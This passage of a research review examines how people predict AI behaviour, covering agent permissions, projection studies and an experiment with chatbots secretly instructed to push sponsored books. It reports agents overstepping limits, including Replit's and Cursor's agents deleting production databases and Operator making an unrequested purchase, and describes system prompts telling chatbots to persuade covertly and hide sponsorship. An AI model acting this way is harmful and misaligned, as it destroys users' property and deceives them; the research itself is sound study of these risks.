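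The display improved driving only in fog, where it had not improved drivers' knowledge. Monsaingeon and colleagues suspect that drivers in fog reacted to the cloud's colour and size at the edge of their vision without reading the message. The sounds and vibrations could also explain the result, because the researchers did not test the parts of the display separately. People with the richer display found the driving more demanding, and their trust in the automation grew more over the three weeks. Their driving does little to justify that extra trust, since it was no better in three of the four situations.

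### AI agents with permissions

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as editing files or buying things. Its permissions determine what it can do, and its autonomy setting determines how often it stops to ask. These settings work much like cockpit modes, since the agent may respond to the same request by asking a question under one setting and making a purchase under another.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. This looks like a mode error in the classic sense, because he asked for information as if the agent could only search, but its configuration also let it pay.

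A coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains. The token also allowed the deletion of production data, but nothing showed this, so the configuration was hidden even from the people who had set up the agent. They could not have discovered it by watching the agent's behaviour on earlier tasks, however closely.

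In another case the user had written the setting himself. A company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze, but it deleted his production database anyway. He knew which instruction was in force but misjudged its effect. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, while a permission enforced by the software actually limits what the agent can do. Several of Sarter and Woods's pilots made a similar mistake. They entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. The researchers suggest that the pilots treated the system like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be followed.

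Even an ordinary settings menu can mislead people about how an AI system will behave. ChatGPT began addressing some users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including users who had switched off memory and personalisation.

Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how it is deployed. That is plausible, but they studied separate incidents and did not compare one model on one task under two settings. They classified 38 of the 695 incidents as cases where users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. That count is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the incidents had to attract public attention first, and the reports rarely describe approval requirements or other settings consistently. Incident reports also don't measure what mode users thought the machine was in, which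 Eom and Lee did 400 times for each design by stopping the machine and asking.

### How far the comparison goes

Aircraft and cars have a finite list of modes. The standard cruise control in Eom and Lee's experiment has six internal states and seven possible driver actions, so a table with 42 cells covers every combination. Eom and Lee used such a table to check whether, in their designs, the same driver action always leads to the same next mode when the display shows the same current mode. Nobody can draw up this table for a system prompt, which can be any text and has to deal with any message a user might type. An agent's permissions are more like aircraft modes, because there are only so many of them and software can enforce them. But a user who knows that an agent has permission to delete files still doesn't know when it will delete them.

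Cockpit modes also have reliable effects. Below 64 knots, for example, the autothrottle always pushes the levers forward. Instructing a language model to favour brand A only makes that recommendation more likely, so the model can break Eom and Lee's rule even when the user knows its whole configuration. Weak effects also make it hard to tell which configuration is active. Eom and Lee cite research by Horiguchi and colleagues that found the same difficulty with simpler machines, where users struggle to tell modes apart if the machine responds similarly in each.

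Most people who use a chat assistant also have no training, unlike pilots, who train on their aircraft. Aircraft designers want pilots to know the mode, but a deployer may prefer users not to know the assistant's instructions. Both differences suggest that ordinary users will predict an assistant's behaviour less well than the pilots predicted the autothrottle's. However, users who can see the system prompt can read it without a manual, which may help them predict what the assistant will do.

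### Showing the mode

Research on cockpits and cars supports showing people which mode is active, what its goal is and what will make it change. Sarter and Woods recommended displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, including changes it will make without a command. They suggested displaying the system's recent and expected behaviour, and announcing mode changes by sound or touch because pilots' eyes are often busy. They also recommended fewer and simpler modes. Eom and Lee's results support this last recommendation more strongly than they support better displays.

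Jalaeian and colleagues had 13 practitioners each use their design heuristics to rate two technologies. This can show whether designers understand the advice, but not whether users of the resulting products make fewer mode errors. One heuristic is to make signals easy to tell apart, and the orange and red text in Eom and Lee's display illustrates the problem with signals that are too similar.

Designers can also make the machine stop and check with the user. Sarter and Woods warned in 1993 that a system that cannot infer the user's intentions would have to question almost every action, and would interrupt people at the wrong times. Agents that ask for approval face the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that people may start approving requests without reading them, and that the approval step may be missing for the one action where it matters.

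A machine's behaviour can also make it easier to predict. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, programmed a simulated robot to visit five or six targets. One version took the shortest route. Other versions chose their first one or two targets to make the rest of the route easy to guess, even if that made it longer. Online participants watched the robot's first moves and predicted the order of the remaining targets. They did significantly better with the versions designed to be easy to guess. The robot had no hidden modes, but the idea might carry over to an agent that begins with the steps that reveal most about its plan.

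None of these researchers tested the design rule on a language model. An agent's designers could follow it simply by displaying a notice that the agent can spend money from a saved card and will not ask first. That would have warned the journalist who wanted cheap eggs. A shopping assistant could display a similar notice that it has an instruction to favour brand A. But the notice would be equally true whether the assistant recommended brand A 90% of the time or 40%, so a shopper who read it would still not know how often the assistant does so.

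## What do people go by when they cannot see an AI system's settings?

In experiments, people mostly predict a language model as they would predict a person. They project onto it, expecting it to choose what people usually choose and to lean towards what they themselves would choose.

The experiments in this section tested the ordinary behaviour of language models. None of the researchers secretly changed a setting, so the results show what people assume before they have any reason to suspect a hidden instruction.

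### Predicting what GPT-4o would choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to predict an AI chatbot's decisions. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants first made nine choices for themselves, with payoffs in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then learned that the chatbot had faced the same problems thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and predicted its average answer. Each prediction within 10% of the true average earned 100 tokens.

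The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of the problems were about risk, one was about patience, four were about generosity to a stranger, and two were strategic games, the prisoner's dilemma and a guessing game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

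| Problem | Average human choice | Average prediction of GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance of tripling the bet) | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of getting 2.5 times the bet) | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that beats 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
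| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number in the guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 |

*Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025) reports that, in all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale where 0 means the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means it equals the model's, the problems scored between 0.08 and 0.20. The researchers committed to this measure and both of their main hypotheses before collecting any data.

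The participants in the first row of the table expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less. The scale does not measure direction, so the score of 0.15 for that problem makes it look as if they had moved a little towards the right answer.

Participants could read the exact instruction the chatbot received, which told it to act as a decision-making agent and follow the user's instructions strictly. But they did not know which model it was, and the model made a large difference when He and colleagues gave the same prompts to three others. GPT-4o cooperated in 10% of prisoner's dilemmas, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 93%. When asked how many of 100 tokens to give away, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro gave 89 on average and Gemini-1.5-Flash gave none.

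This raises an objection to the main result. As in the brand A example, the best forecast is an average, here over the models that might be answering, and that average may be far from GPT-4o's choice. For a few problems, the participants' predictions did fit one of the smaller models better than they fitted people. However, in all nine problems their predictions are closer to the human average than to a simple average of the four models' choices, although only barely for the first bet.

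Neither people who used AI at least two days a week nor people who paid for a subscription were more accurate than the other participants. The 11% of participants who copied text from the page during the study made errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them pasted the problems into a chatbot.

### Two kinds of projection

He and colleagues describe people's predictions with a formula:

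predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × the model's bias

The model's bias is its actual choice minus the average human choice, and *r* is the share of that bias that people anticipate. If *r* is below 1, people expect the model to be more like the average person than it is, which the researchers call anthropomorphic projection. ρ measures self-projection, or how much people expect the model to share their own preferences. Someone with correct beliefs has *r* = 1 and ρ = 0.

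Suppose that a person would give away 20 tokens, that people on average give 40, and that the model gives 50. Its bias is 10. With ρ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the person predicts

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 32.

That is 18 tokens too low. Self-projection accounts for 10 of them, because the person gives 20 less than average and half of that difference carries over into the prediction. The other 8 come from the part of the model's bias that the person didn't anticipate. By the same formula, a more generous person, who would give 60 tokens, predicts 52 and is almost right by luck. The average of the two predictions is 42, which is the human average plus a fifth of the model's bias. Self-projection cancels out across a group with varied tastes, so a researcher looking only at group averages would miss it.

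The researchers estimated ρ by measuring how much people's predictions rose with their own choices. The estimate was between 0.35 and 0.49 in eight of the problems, so someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average tended to predict that the model would give 3 to 5 tokens more. In the prisoner's dilemma it was 0.15, so people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate about 15 percentage points higher than people who defected did. These estimates are probably too low, because people's own choices are partly random, which hides some of the connection. Corrected estimates for the betting and giving problems are 0.41 to 0.55.

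Participants always chose for themselves before predicting the model's choice, so they may have repeated their own answers. To check, the researchers also asked them to predict how much the model would give from 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. Participants who had been more generous in the other giving problems predicted that the model would be more generous. Choices in each of those problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in predictions, while choices in either betting problem explained at most 4%. This suggests that people project a trait such as generosity onto the model and not just a remembered number, although some may have scaled up their own answer for 100 tokens.

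In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices in the nine problems. These participants projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, and slightly more in most problems. But in every problem their average prediction was closer to people's choices than the first group's had been to GPT-4o's. For the gift from 100 tokens, they predicted 24 and people gave 20. The two groups differed in age and other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is large.

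Projection, or predicting others' choices from your own, is a reasonable habit that people also apply to AI models, where it works badly. Your own choice is some evidence of what other people will choose, because you are one of them. It is much weaker evidence of what a particular model will choose, since the model's average answer to a given prompt is the same for every user.

### How a better model can leave a user worse off

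People who mispredict an AI system may also delegate the wrong decisions to it. In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, some of them can end up worse off when the system becomes better aligned, meaning its choices move closer to what people want.

Imagine someone deciding how much to give to an unfamiliar charity. This person can research the charity and find the right amount, give a usual amount without any research, or let an AI model decide. The loss from giving the wrong amount is the square of the error, so being off by $10 counts as a loss of 100. The usual amount is typically off by $10. Research would take so much time and effort that it would cost this person more than 100. The person has *r* = 0.5 and so expects the AI model to be off by only half as much as it really is. (The numbers are invented.)

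| | Old model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | $22 | $18 |
| Error the person expects | $11 | $9 |
| Loss the person expects from using the model | 121 | 81 |
| Loss from giving the usual amount | 100 | 100 |
| What the person does | Gives the usual amount | Lets the model decide |
| Loss the person actually suffers | 100 | 324 |

The improved model is more accurate than the old one but still less accurate than going by the usual amount. It improved just enough for the person to start using it. Someone with correct beliefs would use neither model, so they would lose nothing from the upgrade. If the model kept improving until it was off by less than $10, the first person would gain from it too.

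Self-projection has a similarly odd effect, in that it can leave a person with more unusual taste better off. Suppose that the model always makes the ideal choice for the average person, and that ρ is 0.5. A person whose ideal gift is $19 away from the average expects the model to miss by $9.50, lets it decide and has a loss of 361. A person whose ideal is $21 away expects a miss of $10.50, gives the usual amount instead and has a loss of only 100.

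These results depend on the mathematical model's assumptions. In the experiment, participants made predictions but never decided whether to let GPT-4o choose for them, so how often real users lose out this way remains untested.

### Predicting which questions a model will get right

People also project when a question has a correct answer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly and was no more likely to fail on the problems people found hard.

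They then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual success rate. But the estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly varied with difficulty.

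The estimates for a human fell from 85% to 30% as difficulty rose, about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. But among the most optimistic tenth of those who judged a human, estimates fell almost exactly as they did for ChatGPT. People may therefore think of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths, rather than only half applying human standards to it. This reading is tentative because that tenth was only about 20 people.

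After seeing ChatGPT answer one problem, participants also revised their estimates much as they would for a person. The paper's coefficients imply that a correct answer to a very hard problem raised their confidence about 13 percentage points more than a correct answer to a very easy one. A mistake on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a mistake on a hard one. This makes sense for a human student, since someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at harder ones. But for this version of ChatGPT, a mistake on an easy problem was no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one.

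Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern among potential users of a chatbot that gives parenting advice. When answers gave equally little information about the chatbot's quality, those that looked less like what a person would expect reduced trust and later use. The researchers suggest that making an AI system seem more human can backfire because it encourages people to judge it by human standards.

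A user who tries a few questions before relying on an assistant has to guess from the results how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function, which maps how a person saw a model answer one question to their belief that it will answer another correctly. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected almost 19,000 such examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, ethics and arithmetic.

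For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how well it would answer the other. An answer about a television sitcom, for example, does not change what most people believe about the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and focused on those. BERT predicted that people would revise their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

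People's generalisations were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy. People who saw a correct answer became more confident that the model could identify which of two short stories described a clear moral wrong, but Llama-2 failed to do so. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models' performance with the beliefs people would form about them. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best, scoring 0.57 against 0.47 to 0.53 for the others. For users who demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last. The researchers conclude that a more capable model can do worse in high-stakes use because people become overconfident about it. But the differences at that threshold were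 tiny, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. The beliefs also came from BERT rather than directly from people, and BERT was trained on people's judgments of unnamed, hypothetical models.

### Do people expect a machine to be more rational?

People also have expectations of AI systems that projection does not explain. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment with guessing games like the one GPT-4o faced. If every player expects the others to reason perfectly, everyone should choose zero. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should guess above 67, which means that nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to zero. More people chose zero against language models than against other people. Most of those who chose zero against the models said they expected the models to work this out, and others expected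 the models to be more cooperative. People with strong strategic reasoning were especially likely to choose zero.

By contrast, participants in the experiment with GPT-4o predicted an average guess of 49, almost the same as the human average of 51. Both results can be true because one experiment measured how people play against a model and the other measured what they expect it to choose for a user. A minority of strategic thinkers can also change how many people choose zero without moving the average prediction much. Some people probably base their predictions on their idea of machines, and many others on how people behave.

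Neither starting point is reliable. GPT-4o's average guess was 24, well below the human average but far from zero, when He and colleagues made it answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons first might choose differently. The researchers expect self-projection to continue with newer models, because people with different tastes will still be predicting the same answer, but they leave open whether those models will behave more as people expect. The four models they tested date from 2024, so the error sizes in their table may not apply to current assistants.

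### Why a hidden configuration should make projection matter more

None of these experiments compared a visible configuration with a hidden one, so the rest of this section is inference. In the invented example, the person predicted that the model would give away 32 tokens, but it gave 50. If a deployer secretly instructed the model to be more generous and it gave 80, the person would have no reason to change the prediction, and the error would grow from 18 tokens to 48.

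If the person could read the instruction but still anticipated only a fifth of its effect, the prediction would rise to 38 and the error would be 42, so disclosure would help only slightly. It would help much more if reading the instruction also made the person better at anticipating its effect, which would raise *r*.

People may also project more when they know less about a system. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people combine a vague impression of what is hard for an AI system with a clearer idea of what is hard for humans. The vaguer the impression, the more weight people put on human difficulty. By the same logic, hiding the configuration should make people rely more on human standards and their own preferences, because it gives them less information about the system.

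Hidden settings should also make it harder to generalise from past answers. A shop might tell its assistant to favour brand A for jackets but give it no instruction about tents. Questions about jackets and tents look alike to a customer, who would reasonably expect the assistant to treat them the same way.

The effect might be smaller, or even go the other way. A customer who suspects that a shop has instructed its assistant may stop expecting it to share their tastes. A hidden instruction can also, by chance, make projection more accurate. If the deployer in the example had told the model to be thriftier, and it gave 35 tokens instead of 50, the prediction of 32 would have been nearly right.

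An experiment could test this inference by showing the instruction to some participants and hiding it from others, provided that the instruction strongly changes the model's choices. If hiding the instruction increases projection, the participants who cannot read it will have a higher ρ and a lower *r* than those who can.

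## Can users tell that a hidden instruction is at work?

Most regular users of chatbots know or suspect that a company's instructions shape the answers they get. Yet when researchers secretly instructed a shopping chatbot to push certain books, fewer than a quarter of its customers reported any bias. Unlike the experiments on projection, this one hid a setting, but it tested whether customers noticed the bias and didn't ask anyone to predict what the chatbot would do.

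### What users know about system prompts

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025 and found that they cover seven topics: the assistant's role, its abilities, its communication style, safety and legal rules, technical operation, values, and the quality of its answers. Only 32 came from official sources, while 1,107 came from an online collection of prompts for single-purpose chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners. The rest came from open-source systems or from people who had extracted them from commercial products.

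None of the seven topics is about favouring a sponsor. An instruction to do so could fall under several of them, but a deployer would have little reason to publish it, so the collection cannot show how common such instructions are. It does show that prompts can change what users get. Anthropic's prompts for Claude at first allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes within limits, but within months they ruled out graphic content of that kind.

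The researchers also surveyed 109 English-speaking users, about nine in ten of whom used AI at least weekly. Among all respondents, 43% said they had known that system prompts exist, 45% said they had suspected something like them, and 12% said they had been unaware. This part of the survey introduced system prompts with real examples, so some people may have overstated what they had suspected.

Participants were fairly comfortable with system prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower numbers mean more comfort, they gave safety rules an average of 1.76 and instructions about the assistant's role 2.39. But 84% saw risks. When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, they gave the most to biased worldviews, an average of 16. One participant expected companies to manipulate an assistant's answers for their own benefit, which is close to what happened in the book experiment.

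When asked whether they wanted to see system prompts, 68% of participants said definitely, 21% said it depended on the situation and 11% said no. Most wanted to see them even though 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks. Some of those who said it depended would want to look when the assistant gave legal, medical or financial advice, or when it refused an innocent request. A refusal is easy to notice, but a recommendation that favours a sponsor looks like any other, so a user who checks the prompt only when something seems wrong may never check it.

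Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. Many preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options. The survey recorded what people said they wanted, and did not test whether they could recognise the effect of an instruction in an assistant's answers.

### Secretly sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards. Some used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

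Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got the five books that best matched the request, and the software randomly marked one of them as sponsored. On the search page, two of every ten books were sponsored. Sponsorship therefore did not depend on how good a book was or how well it suited the customer.

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Customers who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
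| Search | Top of each results page | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the row, with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | First in the row, and the model had an instruction to push them | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | The same push, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The same push, with an instruction to avoid suspicion | 40.7% |

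Customers who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. Customers using search chose one about that often, and using a chatbot instead added little. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34 percentage points over the placement-only chatbot. The five models did not differ significantly from one another in any version.

Even in the plain persuasion version, the system prompt instructed the model never to mention sponsorship or its intention to persuade, and to refuse requests to recite the prompt. A suspicious customer was therefore unlikely to learn much by asking. The concealed version added instructions to make the persuasion undetectable to customers and to keep all the book descriptions similar in length.

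The customers' satisfaction gave them little reason for suspicion. Their confidence that the book suited them averaged about 3.8 out of 5 in every version. When the researchers offered each person $1 instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Customers therefore seemed to value a sponsored book that a chatbot had talked them into choosing about as much as others valued a book they had chosen without persuasion.

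### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, each customer answered a survey question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and ticked the ones the chatbot or search page seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

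For example, a customer who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. A customer who ticked one sponsored book and missed two others scored 100%, because omissions do not lower the score.

| Version | Reported any bias | Share of ticked books that were sponsored, among those who reported bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
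| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score is roughly the first column multiplied by the second. With plain persuasion, 22.3% of customers reported bias and 80.1% of the books they ticked were sponsored, which gives a score of 17.9%. Even if those customers had ticked only sponsored books, the score would have been 22.3%. Most customers scored zero because they reported no bias, and those who did report it were usually right about which books were sponsored.

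Some people report bias whatever the chatbot does. Every version in the experiment included sponsored books, but the placement-only chatbot is the closest to a neutral baseline because it described every book neutrally. About 11% of its customers still reported bias. That share was about 12 percentage points higher with plain persuasion and about 4 points higher with concealed persuasion, though the 4-point difference could be due to chance. A few customers of the concealed version probably did notice that it was promoting sponsored books, because 68% of the books they ticked were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

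A single customer's impression is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot. Suppose one in five shopping assistants persuades customers the way the plain version did, and the rest behave like the placement-only version. The chance that a customer is dealing with a persuading assistant would then be about 34% if the customer reports bias and about 18% if the customer notices nothing, compared with 20% before the customer says anything.

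The wording of the question matters too. In the version with labels, the researchers warned customers that the chatbot would promote some products, and they labeled each promoted book, but 60% of customers still said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that many people failed to detect the promotion, perhaps because they did not connect the labels with the chatbot's advice. But some customers may have seen the labels and not considered it bias to advertise products after telling them about it.

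The same could have happened without labels. A customer might have noticed that the chatbot raved about one book but assumed it did so because the book was a good match. The 22.3% figure may therefore understate how many people noticed that the chatbot was favouring a book.

People who had just chosen a recommended book may also have been reluctant to call the recommendation biased. But everyone in the experiment had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. The results come from one short session about inexpensive books, and people might be more alert when buying a laptop or choosing a pension.

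### What gives a chatbot away

Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored books and other books. Three language models labelled the tactics in each description, and their labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample. When the chatbots did not have to conceal their persuasion, they used superlatives and emotional language in almost all descriptions of sponsored books and rarely in the others. Outright false claims were uncommon. The table shows how four other differences shrank when the chatbots had to conceal their persuasion.

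| How sponsored books differed from the others | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The description links the book to the customer's tastes | 65 points more often | 33 points more often |
| It adds caveats or warnings | 55 points less often | 38 points less often |
| It is flat and minimal | 42 points less often | 8 points less often |
| Length | 67 words longer | 29 words longer |

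Customers could have seen most of these clues only by comparing descriptions. A long, warm paragraph about one novel is suspicious only if the other four novels got a dull sentence each. The model with the concealment instruction gave the other books fuller descriptions, which removed much of the contrast. It still wrote more about the sponsored books, despite the instruction to keep lengths similar.

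Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the placement-only chatbot, plain persuasion led 34 more customers in 100 to choose a sponsored book, and concealed persuasion led 14 more. The concealment instruction removed about 60% of the extra sales and about two thirds of the extra reports of bias. It seems to have worked mainly by making the chatbot push less, with little sign that it made the same amount of persuasion much harder to see. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, since differences in tactics and wording accounted for over 90% of the sales gap between the two versions.

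This is a poor trade-off for a sponsor if customers who notice the persuasion don't mind it, and most in this experiment didn't seem to mind. They rated their experience with the persuading chatbot 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the placement-only chatbot.

### Which kinds of steering people recognise

Chatbots can also steer users in matters other than sales. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied 11 "dark patterns", meaning manipulative or deceptive ways of guiding a user in conversation. They drew the patterns from earlier research and 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and language models. The patterns include flattery, favouring a brand, political steering, posing as an expert and prying into private matters.

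The researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, most of whom used language models at least several times a week. For each pattern, participants compared two chatbot answers, one with the pattern and one without. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation.

Participants readily recognised behaviour that broke a strong social norm, such as sexual role-play or pretending to have professional authority. They also noticed behaviour that interfered with their goals, and flagged answers that seemed biased or commercially motivated, intruded on their privacy, sounded overconfident or agreed with the user without good reason. They were more likely to miss politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or to accept them as normal for a chatbot. This happened especially when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the AI system and doubted their own judgment.

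The interview participants had two advantages over the customers in the book experiment, most of whom did not report a commercial motive. They saw a neutral answer beside the manipulative one, and they were evaluating the answers rather than trying to find a book. The interviews therefore show which clues people can recognise under favourable conditions, but not how often people notice them in everyday use, particularly since the group was small, young and well educated.

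Shi and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on websites. In an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive designs provoked a backlash, while subtle ones often went unnoticed. The persuading chatbot provoked no such backlash, at least before customers learned about the sponsorship. Perhaps people take enthusiasm in a conversation for good service but see repeated prompts on a web page as an obstacle.

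Recognising a dark pattern is also different from detecting a hidden instruction. Shi and colleagues count a pattern whether it was intended or arose by accident in training, since a user usually can't tell which. For example, Neumann and colleagues recount that when GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI changed its system prompt to reduce the problem. A user who put the remaining flattery down to a hidden instruction would have been mistaken, because the instruction made the model flatter people less.

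Political steering may be even harder to judge. The incidents behind that pattern include chatbots that boosted particular politicians or described elections in a one-sided way without stating an agenda. People who disagree with the slant can use their own opinions as a comparison, much like the neutral answer in the interviews, but people who agree with it may see nothing unusual. If they project their political views onto a chatbot as they do their economic preferences, they would expect the slanted answer. Researchers who test whether people can detect political instructions should therefore report results separately for those who share the slant and those who don't.

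### Why labels changed few choices

In the book experiment, the warning and labels raised reports of bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but the share of customers who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That drop was not statistically significant, though the labels may still have had an effect, because the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two versions, but tested the one without labels in January 2026 and the one with labels in February.

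Still, the effect was much smaller than the effect of the persuasion itself. Salvi and colleagues suggest that customers saw which books had a sponsor but did not recognise the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. The chatbot used nearly the same tactics with the labels as without them, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books. Caveats and warnings about the other books, which had no label, had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of them. A customer who discounted the praise for the sponsored book could still have believed the faint criticism of the other four. However, the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so the association does not prove that the criticism caused the choices.

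Some customers may have understood the labels and not cared. The software had picked the sponsored book at random from the five best matches for their request, so on average it was as good as the others, and choosing it had no obvious downside. This fits the interviews by Shi and colleagues, in which some participants recognised a manipulative answer but accepted or even preferred it because it was convenient, comforting or entertaining.

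Researchers could separate indifference from misunderstanding by making the sponsored books worse matches. Customers who understood the labels would then have a reason to avoid those books, while customers who didn't would keep choosing them. The test would also be more realistic, because real sponsors may well pay to promote products that would not otherwise make the list.

Customers' choices after the experiment give some support to the idea that the labels had not told them everything. The researchers explained the experiment's purpose, identified the sponsored books and again offered $1 instead of the book. In the version with labels, 23 of the 400 customers switched from the book to the money and 3 switched the other way. This net drop of 5 percentage points was the same as in the other two persuasion versions, where nobody had received a warning. Either the explanation told these customers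 something new, or they disliked hearing that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

### Missing the instruction but predicting the behaviour

People who cannot detect a hidden instruction may still be able to predict what the system will do. In the book experiment, the sponsored book usually came first in the row and received the warmest description. A customer could have noticed that the first book got the most praise and correctly predicted the same for the next five. But the customer might also have assumed that the shop lists the best match first, and so answered that there was no bias. This person would score zero for detection and nearly 100% for prediction.

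Users can also detect a sponsored book without being able to predict the next one. Someone who correctly ticked a book as sponsored, but had not noticed that sponsored books came first, would have only a 20% chance of guessing which of the next five was sponsored.

A person can give the best possible answer to both questions and still miss every hidden instruction. In the brand A example, one in five assistants has the hidden instruction. Those assistants recommend A 90% of the time, and the others recommend it 30% of the time. Suppose a user knows these numbers and sees the assistant recommend A once.

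| | Before the first answer | After one recommendation of A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant has the instruction | 20% | 43% |
| Best answer to "Does it have the instruction?" | No | No |
| Chance that its next answer will be A | 42% | 56% |
| Best forecast of its next answer | Not A | A |

The user should still say that the assistant probably has no hidden instruction, but should now expect it to recommend A again. If the first answer had been another brand, the user would have even more reason to say there was no instruction. In a detection test that allows only one answer from the assistant, this user would therefore miss every hidden instruction. In a prediction test, the same user would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for someone who ignored the first answer.

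The timing of the question makes detection and prediction even harder to compare. Salvi and colleagues asked about bias after customers had chosen their books, and in most versions nothing had prompted the customers to look for it. Someone who had to predict the chatbot's next recommendation during the conversation would pay attention to different things and might notice a pattern that a shopper would miss. The low detection scores measure how well people notice bias when they are absorbed in shopping, as they usually are when they use such a chatbot, but not how well the same people could predict its recommendations if they tried.

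Failing to detect a hidden instruction should hurt users' predictions more when they move from one assistant to another. The customer who expects the first book to get the most praise will predict well as long as the shop keeps its instruction. If the shop drops the instruction, or the customer goes to a competitor that never had one, the old pattern may no longer hold. A customer who knew that the praise came from a sponsorship deal would at least have reason to doubt that it would carry over.

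## Does knowing the configuration, or being told what to expect, make predictions accurate?

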